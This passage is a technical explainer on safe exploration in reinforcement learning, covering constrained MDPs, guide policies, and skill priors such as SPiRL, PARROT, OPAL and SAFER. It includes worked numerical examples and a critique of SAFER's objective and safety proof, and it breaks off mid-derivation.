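# Safe skill priors and guide policies in reinforcement learning: carrying safe behaviour from a controlled setting into a new task

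## The problem: learning a new task without making the dangerous mistakes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Safe skill priors and guide policies are ways to avoid the most harmful errors in this process. The agent first learns what is dangerous in a setting where mistakes do little harm, such as a simulator, a laboratory or a set of recordings, and engineers then carry that knowledge into the intended task.

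Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most of the field's successes came from simulators, where an agent can try anything without consequence. They expected training to move into the real world as people applied reinforcement learning to settings that are hard to simulate, especially those that involve humans. Safe reinforcement learning is the research area that addresses the resulting risks. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise reward in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The distinction between learning and deployment is important because a robot that is harmless once deployed may still have done serious damage during training.

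### A robot among hazards

A small wheeled robot has to drive across a flat floor to a marked spot, with several hazard zones in between. Once it can do this, its owner gives it a new spot to reach, but the hazards are as dangerous as before. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on simulated tasks of this kind. The robot senses the relative position of nearby objects. Its reward depends on its distance from the goal, with a bonus for arriving, and every unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1.

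The robot's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The return is the total reward that the robot collects, and the cost is a separate signal that is positive when something unsafe happens. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts these together. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$, a cost limit $d$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's problem is

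$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that may happen when the robot follows $\pi$. The discount factor makes later events count for less, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ an unsafe step a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the total. Many experiments drop the discount and add up the costs of an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish.

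A policy counts as safe in this framework if its average total cost stays within the limit, so a safe policy can still take some unsafe actions. With a limit of 5, for example, a robot that averages four steps inside a hazard zone per episode counts as safe.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons to keep cost separate from reward instead of subtracting a fixed penalty for every unsafe step. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't account for a requirement to be safe during training, even if the final policy avoids the hazards. They also conjecture that a constraint should transfer between tasks better than a reward does; for example, "Do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

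### Critics, multipliers and divergences

Most of the methods rely on the same few pieces of machinery. A critic is a learned function that predicts how much reward or cost lies ahead. The version for cost, the safety critic, estimates

$$Q^c_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big],$$

which is the total future cost if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. In practice the critic is a neural network. Training moves its prediction for one step towards the cost that the robot has just incurred plus the discounted prediction for the next step. For a robot about to roll into a hazard zone, a good critic returns a high number for "straight on" and a low one for "turn left".

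A Lagrange multiplier turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price $\lambda$ on cost. The agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. While the robot's cost is above the limit the price climbs, and avoiding hazards becomes worth more than reaching the goal quickly. Once the cost falls below the limit the price drops again. This removes the need to guess a penalty, but the price goes up only after the robot has already incurred the cost. Yang and colleagues point out that SAC-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm of this type, reaches a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then.

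The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} .$$

Suppose that near a hazard a cautious policy turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while an untrained policy picks either with probability 0.5. The divergence of the untrained policy from the cautious one is 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). In the other direction it is 0.37, so the order matters. If the first policy sometimes takes an action to which the second gives zero probability, the divergence of the first from the second is infinite. A penalty on the divergence of a new policy from an old one is therefore heaviest for actions that the old policy almost never took.

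### Three promises

"Safe" can mean at least three things for the robot: its final policy respects the cost limit, every policy it uses while learning respects the limit from the first episode, or it never enters a hazard zone. People often confuse these meanings, partly because the same CMDP can be used to model the first two. The formula above defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues note, it does not specify how to explore acceptably while learning one.

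The invented figures below show how much the promises differ. The robot has a limit of 5 unsafe steps per episode, and each row gives five episodes from one stage of training.

| Stage of training | Unsafe steps in five episodes | Average | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 22, 35, 18, 30 | 29 | 5 |
| Midway | 12, 3, 9, 0, 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Final policy | 0, 12, 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 1 |

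If five episodes are enough to estimate the average, the final policy is safe, with an average of 3 unsafe steps per episode against a limit of 5. The robot was not safe throughout learning, since the averages at the start and midway were both above the limit, and those two stages account for 175 of the 190 unsafe steps. Even the finished robot still enters hazard zones. One of its last five episodes contains 12 unsafe steps, but the other four contain so few that the average stays below the limit.

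*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint, several of them stricter than a limit on average cost. One requires the total cost of each episode to stay within the limit with probability 1, so the episode with 12 unsafe steps would violate it. Another applies the limit at every step, again with probability 1, and setting that limit to zero means that no violations are allowed.

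They also use an inequality that relates the average to the chance of an accident. The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of unsafe states in it. If the robot averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, the probability of an accident is at most 10%. If it averages 5, the inequality gives no information, because no probability exceeds 1. A limit on average cost therefore constrains the chance of an accident when the limit is very small, but barely does so at the sizes that make a benchmark task easy to learn.

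The choice of promise also determines what an experimenter should measure. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's performance, whether it satisfies the constraint, and the cost rate, or average cost per step over the whole of training. If each episode in the table lasted 1,000 steps, the cost rate over those fifteen episodes would be about 0.013. They want this figure to cover all of the agent's actual experience, not only separate test runs, where a policy often looks better than it did while exploring. The cost rate does not show when the accidents happened or how they clustered.

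### Why safety from the first step needs prior knowledge

A new robot does not know that the coloured patches on the floor are dangerous. Its safety critic starts with arbitrary estimates, which only cost signals can correct. García and Fernández note in their survey that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state as undesirable. A method that learns the probability of disaster from experience must, in the case of a helicopter, crash it repeatedly to estimate that probability. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) also describe violations as unavoidable when the cost is unknown and appears only rarely.

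Yang and colleagues trained two constrained algorithms from scratch on their navigation tasks. In the two simpler layouts, both eventually learned safe policies, but their average episode cost exceeded the limit early in training. In the hardest layout, where the goal and every hazard moved between episodes, neither reached safe performance. Better optimisation alone will not make the first few episodes safe, because the agent still lacks the information it needs to act safely.

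That information has to come from outside the new task. In transfer learning, the source task is the controlled setting where the agent learns the safe behaviour, and the target task is the new one, where it reuses that behaviour and where mistakes matter. Safe behaviour can be transferred in three forms.

- **A restricted set of skills.** A skill is a reusable action or short sequence of actions, such as "curve left around an obstacle". The robot represents each skill by a vector, and a decoder turns the vector into motor commands. In the target task its policy chooses among these vectors (latent actions) in place of raw motor commands. A skill prior, a model learned from earlier data, indicates which skills are likely in a given state.
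- **A guide that can act.** The guide is a policy that already behaves safely. While a second policy, the student, learns the target task, the guide can choose some of the actions. The acting policy is whichever of the two, or whichever mixture of them, is moving the robot at the time.
- **A penalty for leaving recorded behaviour.** Here the prior knowledge sits in a dataset that some other policy, the behaviour policy, produced. The agent loses reward, or runs into a constraint, as its own policy departs from the recorded one, often by the measure of KL divergence. This is behaviour regularisation.

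Even a robot given a good starting point needs something to keep restraining it while it improves. García and Fernández warn in their survey that exploration after the initial training leads the agent into states it has no information about, where the probability of damage rises sharply. They also name two obstacles to transfer in risky domains. The agent must first learn the source task, which it cannot always do safely, and the source task may differ in nature from the target. A simulator or an existing dataset deals with the first obstacle. The second is harder to remove, since a robot that learned to avoid hazards on a dry floor may slide into them on a wet one.

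### Exploring around a safe baseline

The idea of a program that learns from outside advice goes back to John McCarthy in 1959. In Clouse's "ask for help" method of 1997, the learner asked a teacher for an action whenever its estimates of the best and worst available actions were nearly equal. This was a poor sign of uncertainty in mazes, where most actions really are about equally good. Hans and colleagues (2008) based requests for help on danger. They defined a transition as fatal if its reward fell below a threshold, and trained the teacher to maximise the smallest reward still to come.

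*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) is a clear early example of exploration around a safe baseline. Its algorithm, PI-SRL, starts from a controller that does the task safely but badly, and first learns to imitate it by building a memory of state-action pairs. If the agent meets a state within a threshold distance of one in memory, it repeats the stored action. Otherwise the state counts as unknown, the controller acts, and the algorithm stores the new pair. The agent therefore collects examples from the states it reaches through its own imperfect imitation. Simply recording the controller worked much less well. In a helicopter task, an agent using 600,000 pairs recorded over 100 episodes crashed continuously.

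In the next stage, the agent adds a little random noise to the stored actions to find better ones. It learns only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far, and it replaces a stored action only if the new one did better than the estimated value of the state. The controller still takes over in unknown states. The size of the noise, $\sigma$, is the risk parameter.

In a simulated car-parking task, the car collided more as it improved on the original controller. Steering commands ranged from −1 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.0009$, the car had no collisions but parked barely better than the original controller. With $\sigma = 0.09$, it earned the highest total reward, 3,053 over 500 trials, compared with roughly 2,375 for the original controller (an average of 4.75 per trial), but it collided 78.8 times on average in those trials. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.9 caused many more collisions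 and lowered the reward.

A further test casts more doubt on transfer. García and Fernández cloned the controller while the steering had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then raised the noise to 0.3 and turned exploration off. Using the same memory of safe actions, the car now hit the wall repeatedly. Only the physics had changed, so the stored behaviour's safety had depended on the conditions in which it was recorded.

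The rule for calling in the controller also had a weakness, which their later survey acknowledges. Risk jumped from 0 to 1 at the distance threshold, when it could already be too late for the controller's advice. PR-SRL, a 2013 successor, replaced the jump with a smooth curve, so the controller became more likely to act as the agent approached unfamiliar states.

In all of this work, the baseline could already do the task. But the robot with a new goal may have a prior that contains nothing about where the goal is, and that prior still has to keep the robot out of the hazards.

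### Measuring the benefit of transfer

To compare a learner that has prior knowledge with one that starts from scratch, Yang and colleagues define four measures, which they introduced together with their guide method, SaGui. Two concern safety. The safety jump-start is how much closer to the cost limit the learner with prior knowledge is in its first episodes. If $C_{\text{scratch}}$ and $C_{\text{prior}}$ are the two average episode costs at the start, and the learner from scratch is over the limit, then

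$$\text{safety jump-start} = C_{\text{scratch}} - \max(C_{\text{prior}},\, d).$$

The robot in the table began with a cost of 29 and a limit of 5. A prior that lowers the starting cost to 8 gives a jump-start of 21. One that lowers it to 2 gives a jump-start of 24 rather than 27, because reductions below the limit don't count. Time to safety is the difference in the number of interactions the two learners need to bring their cost within the limit. If one learner is safe from the beginning, time to safety is the full number of interactions the other needed.

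The other two measures compare performance fairly only when both methods stay safe. The return jump-start is the difference in return in the first episodes, and time to optimum is the difference in the number of interactions needed to reach the best performance.

These measures adapt older ones from transfer learning without safety, and they share some of the problems that *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes. A jump-start measures only how the learner performs before it starts learning the new task. The time taken to reach a threshold depends on where the threshold is set, so a looser cost limit can make the same prior look less useful. It can also be hard to tell whether a learner has reached its best performance or has only stopped improving temporarily.

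Taylor and Stone distinguish studies that count the training time on the source task from those that treat that time as already spent, and found that most methods did the latter. Yang and colleagues also leave the guide's training out of their evaluation, arguing that it happens in a controlled setting and that one guide can serve many later tasks. This is reasonable for a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. But if the guide trains on a real robot in a laboratory, its crashes are real, and none of the four measures includes them.

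## How skills are learned from recorded behaviour, and why good examples alone do not make them safe

A company that wants to train a driving agent may already have thousands of hours of recorded human driving, and a laboratory may have logs from robots that did other jobs. Skill-learning methods turn these recordings into a new set of controls for the agent, so that most of its available choices resemble something a competent driver or robot has already done. The approach took its present form in late 2020 with three methods, SPiRL, PARROT and OPAL. All three were designed to speed up learning, and the SPiRL and PARROT papers mention safe exploration only as future work.

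### From recordings to latent actions

Engineers start with recorded trajectories, which list the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. They train an encoder to turn an action, or a short run of actions, into a latent vector $z$, and a decoder to turn $z$ back into actions. Training favours accurate reconstruction and also pushes the latent vectors towards a simple distribution, usually the standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension). After training, decoding a random draw from this distribution gives behaviour that resembles the recordings.

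For the target task, engineers usually freeze the decoder and train a new policy $\pi(z \mid s)$ to choose latent actions. Because the frozen decoder can count as part of the environment, almost any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train this policy.

Take a car whose steering angle $a$ runs from −30° to 30°, with positive angles to the left. Suppose that the recorded drivers' angles have a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 2° on a straight road, and a mean of 15° and a standard deviation of 3° on a left-hand bend. A decoder that fits them is

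$$a = 2z \;\;\text{(straight road)}, \qquad a = 15 + 3z \;\;\text{(bend)}.$$

An untrained policy that draws $z$ from the standard normal steers within 4° of straight ahead on about 95% of steps, and does so ten times in a row with probability 0.63. If it drew raw angles evenly from the whole range, it would steer that straight on 13% of steps, and ten times in a row about twice in a billion attempts. With the decoder, even random exploration makes the car follow the bend, drifting a little in its lane, before the policy has learned anything about its destination. To turn off towards a new destination, the policy only has to learn which values of $z$ to favour and where.

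### How PARROT, SPiRL and OPAL differ

The steering decoder is a very simple case of the design that Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parrot*, built for a robot arm. PARROT uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that computes an invertible function $a = f(z; s)$. Because the function runs in both directions, it also gives the exact likelihood of any action:

$$p(a \mid s) = p_z\big(f^{-1}(a; s)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(a; s)}{\partial a}\right| .$$

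The first factor is the height of the bell curve at the latent vector that produces $a$. The second corrects for how much the decoder stretches or squeezes the space around that vector. On the straight road, the decoder stretches the space by a factor of 2, so the likelihood of an angle $a$ is $p_z(a/2)/2$.

Singh and colleagues ran scripted policies with random variation and kept only the trajectories that ended with a successful grasp or rearrangement, which gave them 50,000 trajectories of 25 steps each. The new policy starts as the standard normal distribution, so its first actions are samples from the prior. The policy learned to handle objects absent from the recordings, on tasks where an agent without the prior made no progress.

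Because the mapping is invertible, the new policy can still produce any action. A 20° turn on the straight road needs $z = 10$. Random draws land that far from zero with a probability of about $10^{-23}$, but the policy can learn to choose it. Singh and colleagues count this as a strength because the agent can improve on its recordings, but it also leaves every dangerous action available.

SPiRL, introduced in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020), uses an encoder $q$ to compress a skill, which is a whole sequence of $H$ actions, into a ten-dimensional vector $z$. Pertsch and colleagues also train a skill prior, a network $p_a(z \mid s)$, to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_a)$. This divergence is large when the prior gives little probability to a skill that occurs in the data, so the prior spreads out to cover everything recorded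 in a state, including any careless behaviour.

In the target task, the policy chooses a skill every $H$ steps and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t, z_t) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z_t \mid s_t)\,\|\,p_a(z_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward summed over the $H$ steps. The weight $\alpha$ works like the Lagrange multiplier on cost, with a target divergence in place of the cost limit. The thing it prices is unfamiliarity, however, and a harmless skill that nobody recorded costs as much as a dangerous one.

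The learned prior mattered a great deal in a simulated maze. Pertsch and colleagues learned skills from 85,000 trajectories in small mazes, then set a goal in a larger maze and rewarded the agent only for reaching it. Of the methods they tried, only SPiRL reached the goal. When they sampled skills evenly instead of from the prior, the agent often ran into walls, even though every skill came from the same recordings. A skill such as "go straight for several steps" is safe in a corridor but causes a collision in front of a wall, so a library of good skills is of limited use without a model of when to use them.

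Ajay, Kumar and colleagues (2020) designed OPAL mainly for offline reinforcement learning. It encodes ten-step stretches of states and actions into eight-dimensional vectors. A prior predicts the vector from the first state alone, and a KL constraint keeps the encoder close to that prediction. Ajay and colleagues then relabel the dataset, replacing each stretch with a single decision, and run an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. On a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, this raised the success rate from 14.9% to 70.3%. Shortening the stretches to one step removed the benefit.

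| | PARROT | SPiRL | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent vector stands for | a single action | a fixed-length action sequence | ten steps of behaviour |
| Decoder's view of the state | at every step | none | at every step |
| What holds the new policy near the recordings | its starting point | a KL penalty towards the skill prior | the learned primitives and the offline algorithm |
| Every action reachable | yes | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

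The second row matters for safety because SPiRL's decoder turns a skill into a complete sequence of commands without observing the state again. If a pedestrian walks into the road during the second step of a skill, the car still carries out the remaining steps. OPAL's decoder is a small policy that observes each new state, so it can correct course if the recordings contain such corrections. Pertsch and colleagues also tried a decoder that observes the state, but found that learning the target task became less stable.

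OPAL has a theoretical bound on how much return the agent can lose by acting through learned primitives. The bound tightens as the recorded policies get closer to the best policy for the new task and as the encoder and decoder reconstruct the data better. It does not limit safety cost.

### What safe recordings leave out

Training on good examples makes the recorded actions more likely. Because probabilities sum to one, some other actions must become less likely, but the training objective does not ensure that these are the unsafe ones.

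Now a car is parked on the right of the straight road. Drivers who pass it safely steer 4° to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 2°, and any angle below 0° leads to a collision. The engineers have removed the trips that ended in a collision, so the data contain no negative angles. A decoder with the same simple form as before is $a = 4 + 2z$, and it steers into the parked car whenever $z$ is below −2, which happens in 2.3% of random draws. The model also assigns a higher likelihood to −0.1°, which causes a collision, than to 8.5°, which passes the car safely, because −0.1° is closer to the average.

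A more flexible model could fit a sharper edge at 0°. But it would have to infer the edge from missing data, and the data look the same whether nobody tried an angle or everyone who tried it crashed.

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, make the stronger claim that a prior trained only on safe actions could encourage unsafe ones. They argue that unsafe actions lie outside the prior's training distribution. Deep generative models handle such inputs badly and sometimes assign them a higher likelihood than the training data. Their method, SAFER, also trains on examples labelled unsafe.

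They tested this on simulated grasping tasks modelled on the game Operation, in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of a box without touching the sides. They trained PARROT only on safe actions from successful attempts. They then computed the likelihood of held-out state-action pairs and measured how many of the high-likelihood pairs were unsafe. Unsafe pairs were concentrated at high likelihoods under PARROT, and much less so under SAFER.

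The result shows that PARROT's likelihood was a poor guide to safety on these tasks, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation. The safe and unsafe pairs came from the same scripted policy with random noise added, so many unsafe actions may have differed only slightly from safe ones, like −0.1° and 0.1° beside the parked car. A smooth model would give both a high likelihood even if it handled distant, unfamiliar actions well. Comparing the likelihood of unsafe actions at different distances from the nearest safe one would help distinguish the two explanations.

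Singh and colleagues trained a prior on grasping alone, then set tasks in which the arm had to put the object down. Success stayed close to zero, and they suspect this was because the recordings never showed the gripper opening. The experiment suggests that a prior restricts actions more the further they are from the recorded behaviour. This prior made a distinctly new action very hard to discover, so it would also prevent some distinctly new dangerous actions. It offers much less protection against slight misjudgements in a familiar movement.

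### Evidence from image models

Research on images supports the general claim that likelihood can mislead. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report that a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. They found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in many kinds of picture, and that changing the network's layers reduced the problem. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, instead propose that simpler images gather in the dense part of the latent space, and their experiments on five flow architectures supported this account. Work on the problem continued with Kim (2026), whose *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* proposes a correction that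 distorts an image more strongly the less it resembles stored training examples.

It is unclear how much of this applies to motor commands. PARROT's flow takes an image as input, but only to represent the state. It computes the likelihood of a short vector of commands, which has no neighbouring pixels and no obvious equivalent of a simple image.

The image studies also do not address the fact that $p(a \mid s)$ measures how likely an action is in a given state, but not how likely the state itself is. If the recordings include no icy roads, the steering decoder still returns a bell curve of angles on an icy road, with nothing to mark it as a guess. García and Fernández's PI-SRL checked how far the current state was from those in its memory and handed control to a safe baseline when the state was unknown. SPiRL, PARROT and OPAL include no such check.

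### What happened when agents learned with the prior

Slack and colleagues also trained agents on six new grasping tasks for 50,000 steps each and counted violations, meaning steps on which the arm touched the box. The safe-only PARROT prior reduced violations on three tasks, most clearly on one where the average fell from 1,055 without a prior to 13 with it. On the other three tasks, the average was higher with PARROT. It rose from 2,045 to 6,332 on one of them, but on the other two the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

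Violations with PARROT spiked early in training. Slack and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since the policy draws most directly on the prior at that stage. The spikes suggest that the prior itself was producing unsafe actions, but they would look the same whether those actions were far from the safe examples or just outside their range.

Removing bad examples was still worthwhile. When Slack and colleagues put unsafe actions from successful attempts back into PARROT's training data, violations went up.

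The agents in these experiments received no signal about safety while learning the new tasks. Their reward was −1 for each step until the object was out of the box and +1 for success, so a policy that scraped the side was not penalised for it. Training with an invertible decoder and this kind of reward can lead the agent away from the safe behaviour in the recordings whenever a riskier route is quicker.

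### Steering diffusion policies, 2025 and 2026

*Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) reviews several variants of SPiRL. For example, ASPiRe weights separate priors from different datasets, and SkiMo adds a model of what each skill does so that the agent can plan with it. Later work applies PARROT's idea to diffusion policies, which many robotics groups now use to imitate demonstrations. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. If this process is deterministic, the same noise in the same state always gives the same action, so the noise can serve as the latent action.

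*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) presents DSRL, a method that freezes the diffusion policy and trains a small second policy to choose its noise. In some real-world robot tasks, DSRL raised success from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes. Unlike a flow, a diffusion model need not be invertible, so some actions may be unreachable, and different noise vectors can produce the same action. *OGPO* (2026) instead fine-tunes the whole policy and includes DSRL among its comparisons.

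Freezing the decoder does not guarantee that its output stays close to the demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the output matches them only while the noise follows the standard normal distribution, which DSRL deliberately changes. As a simple precaution, *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) limits each noise component to between −3 and 3, a range that contains 99.7% of draws from a standard normal. But a trained policy can still choose 3 at every step, which would almost never happen with random noise.

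Their robot had to cross a simulated crowd within 30 seconds without a collision. They trained its diffusion policy only on successful episodes, then ran DSRL for 5,000 further episodes in each of four new scenarios. The success rate hardly fell during learning in two scenarios and dropped slightly in the other two. It fell much more with residual reinforcement learning, which adds a learned correction to the frozen policy's actions, and with a method that retrains the diffusion policy directly.

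A prior built from successes alone therefore doesn't always make learning more dangerous. But the success rate counts both collisions and timeouts as failures, and Nagahisa and colleagues report it relative to the starting policy, so that policy's own collisions are part of the baseline. Their reward also deducted 0.25 for hitting a pedestrian and a smaller amount for passing within 0.2 metres of one. Unlike the grasping robot, this robot was still getting feedback about danger while it learned the new task.

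## Learning a skill space from examples labelled safe and unsafe

The recordings in the parked-car example contain no collisions, so they don't show where a close pass becomes a crash. SAFER, short for "safety skill priors", adds unsafe examples. Slack and colleagues train its decoder on a set of safe recorded actions and a set of unsafe ones, making the safe actions more likely and the unsafe ones less likely.

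Every recorded pair of state and action needs a label, $\omega(s,a)$, which is 1 if the action leads to a violation and 0 otherwise. The goal is a policy whose chance of a violation stays below a tolerance in every state, which is stricter than a limit on the average cost of an episode. But each label covers only one step, so a driver's actions may be labelled safe as the car speeds towards a sharp bend, until it leaves the road. SAFER's theory also assumes that every state has at least one safe action, and a car already going too fast for the bend may not have one.

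### A safety variable from recent states

A single camera image can miss a hazard that earlier images show, such as a cyclist who has just passed behind a van and is about to emerge. SAFER therefore gives its decoder a second input, the safety variable $c$, which a separate network infers from a window of recent states.

In the experiments, the window held 16 states, each an image of 48 by 48 pixels. One network compresses each image into a vector, and a transformer (a network suited to sequences) turns these vectors into a bell curve over the eight components of $c$. The decoder is PARROT's invertible flow with $c$ as an extra input, so $a = f(z; s, c)$. The meaning of $c$ isn't set in advance. The network learns whatever helps the decoder separate safe actions from unsafe ones, while a KL penalty keeps its bell curves close to a fixed prior distribution. When Slack and colleagues removed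 this penalty and treated $c$ as an ordinary vector, training quickly diverged.

### The training objective and why it can diverge

Write $\Lambda$ for the window of recent states, $q(c \mid \Lambda)$ for the network that infers the safety variable and $p(c)$ for its prior. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}\Big[\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s, c) \;-\; \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)\Big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

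The first term rewards the decoder for making safe examples likely, as in PARROT. The second penalises it for making unsafe examples likely, with a weight $\lambda$ that stays fixed, unlike the Lagrange multiplier that rises and falls with cost.

Suppose that the engineers put the collisions with the parked car back into the data, labelled unsafe, and that the steering angles in them have a mean of −1° and a standard deviation of 1°. The safe angles still have a mean of 4° and a standard deviation of 2°. If the decoder must have the simple form $a = m + kz$ and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the objective is highest at

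$$a = 4.56 + 1.12z .$$

A collision now requires $z$ below about −4.1, which happens in roughly 2 of every 100,000 random draws, compared with 2,300 before. The bell curve has moved away from the parked car, but it has also narrowed, which makes some harmless actions rarer too. The share of draws above 8.5°, enough to pass the car widely and safely, falls from 1.2% to 0.02%.

With $\lambda = 0.2$, there is no best decoder, because the objective rises without limit as the curve gets narrower. The logarithm of a likelihood goes to minus infinity as the likelihood approaches zero, so making an improbable action even less probable can increase the second term without limit. Above a certain weight (about 0.13 in this example), this increase outweighs the worse fit to the safe examples.

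Slack and colleagues encountered this instability. They limit the size of each training update and freeze the second term if it starts to diverge. They also tried only very small weights, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Such weights would change almost nothing in the steering example, but they may have more effect in a flexible flow, which can lower the likelihood of an unsafe action with less damage to nearby safe ones.

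The divergence comes from the last step of Slack and colleagues' derivation. They start with a constraint that the likelihood of an unsafe action should rarely exceed a threshold as $c$ varies. Markov's inequality turns this constraint into a penalty on the likelihood, which cannot diverge as the likelihood shrinks because a likelihood is never negative. They then replace the likelihood with its logarithm for numerical stability and present the result as a lower bound on the original objective, but it no longer is one, because $-\log p$ is always greater than $-p$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

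### Learning the target task

In the target task, SAFER freezes the safety-variable network and the decoder, so only the policy learns. At each step, the network computes the mean of $c$ from the latest window, and the decoder combines this mean with the policy's latent action $z$ to produce motor commands.

Using the mean of $c$ discards the width of the bell curve. The curve may be wide when the network can't determine whether a cyclist is behind the van, but the decoder receives the same input as it would from a narrow curve with the same mean. The policy also receives only the current state, but the same latent action in that state can produce different commands after different histories, which may make the task harder to learn.

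SAFER's policy, like PARROT's, learns from the task reward alone, so its only protection during learning comes from the frozen decoder and a limit on the latent actions.

### Clipping latent actions to a range around zero

SAFER restricts every component of $z$ to the range from $-\eta$ to $\eta$. Values near zero are the most typical of the prior, so this restriction removes the unsafe actions if training has pushed them towards the edges of the latent space. For the decoder $a = 4.56 + 1.12z$, setting $\eta = 3$ allows angles from 1.2° to 7.9°, none of which hits the parked car. Nagahisa and colleagues limited a diffusion policy's noise in the same way, but they fixed the limit at 3, whereas SAFER fits it to labelled data.

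Running the decoder backwards gives the latent vector for any recorded action. The procedure starts with a wide range and finds the safe and unsafe recorded actions whose latent vectors fall inside it. It samples from the two groups in the desired proportions, for example 85% safe and 15% unsafe, and sets $\eta$ to the largest latent component in the sample. It repeats these steps until the recorded actions inside the range meet the tolerance.

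The tolerance therefore applies to the mixture of examples in the dataset. If a range contains 800 safe and 200 unsafe recorded actions, 20% are unsafe and the range fails a 15% tolerance. Deleting half the unsafe examples at random lowers the share to 11%, so the same range passes, even though the robot and the decoder are exactly as dangerous as before. A trained policy can also settle in the unsafe part of the range, as with the diffusion policy's clipped noise.

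A narrow range also excludes much useful behaviour, especially when $z$ has many dimensions, because an action is ruled out if even one component falls outside the range. The table shows how much of a standard normal prior lies within various ranges, assuming independent dimensions. The last column is more relevant to SAFER, whose robot arm has five degrees of freedom.

| Range for each component | Share kept, one dimension | Share kept, five dimensions |
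|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 38% | 0.8% |
| ±1 | 68% | 15% |
| ±2 | 95% | 79% |
| ±3 | 99.7% | 99% |

At ±1 in five dimensions, only $0.683^5 \approx 0.15$ of what the prior would normally produce is within reach. Slack and colleagues varied the tolerance on one of their grasping tasks and found that a very tight range lowered both violations and success, since the arm could no longer explore enough to solve the task. A tolerance near 15% (unrelated to the 0.15 above) gave the best balance, and they used it in their main experiments. That task was also one of the six on which they evaluated SAFER. Running such a sweep on a physical robot would cause accidents.

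### The safety proof and the missing Jacobian

Slack and colleagues also offer a proof that some range contains only safe actions, in every state and for every value of the safety variable. They argue in their appendix that an optimal prior gives every safe action a much higher likelihood than any unsafe one, and that latent vectors closer to zero have a higher likelihood. They conclude that, because the decoder is invertible, unsafe actions must lie further from zero than safe ones, so some $\eta$ separates them.

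The first step assumes that training reaches an optimum of the objective. The objective may have no optimum, as the steering example showed, and freezing the second term stops training before it could reach one. The step also assumes a sharper separation between 0.1° and −0.1° beside the parked car than a smooth flow can produce.

The argument fails even if the assumption holds. For an action with $d$ components and latent vector $z = f^{-1}(a; s, c)$, the log-likelihood is

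$$\log p(a \mid s, c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(a; s, c)}{\partial a}\right| .$$

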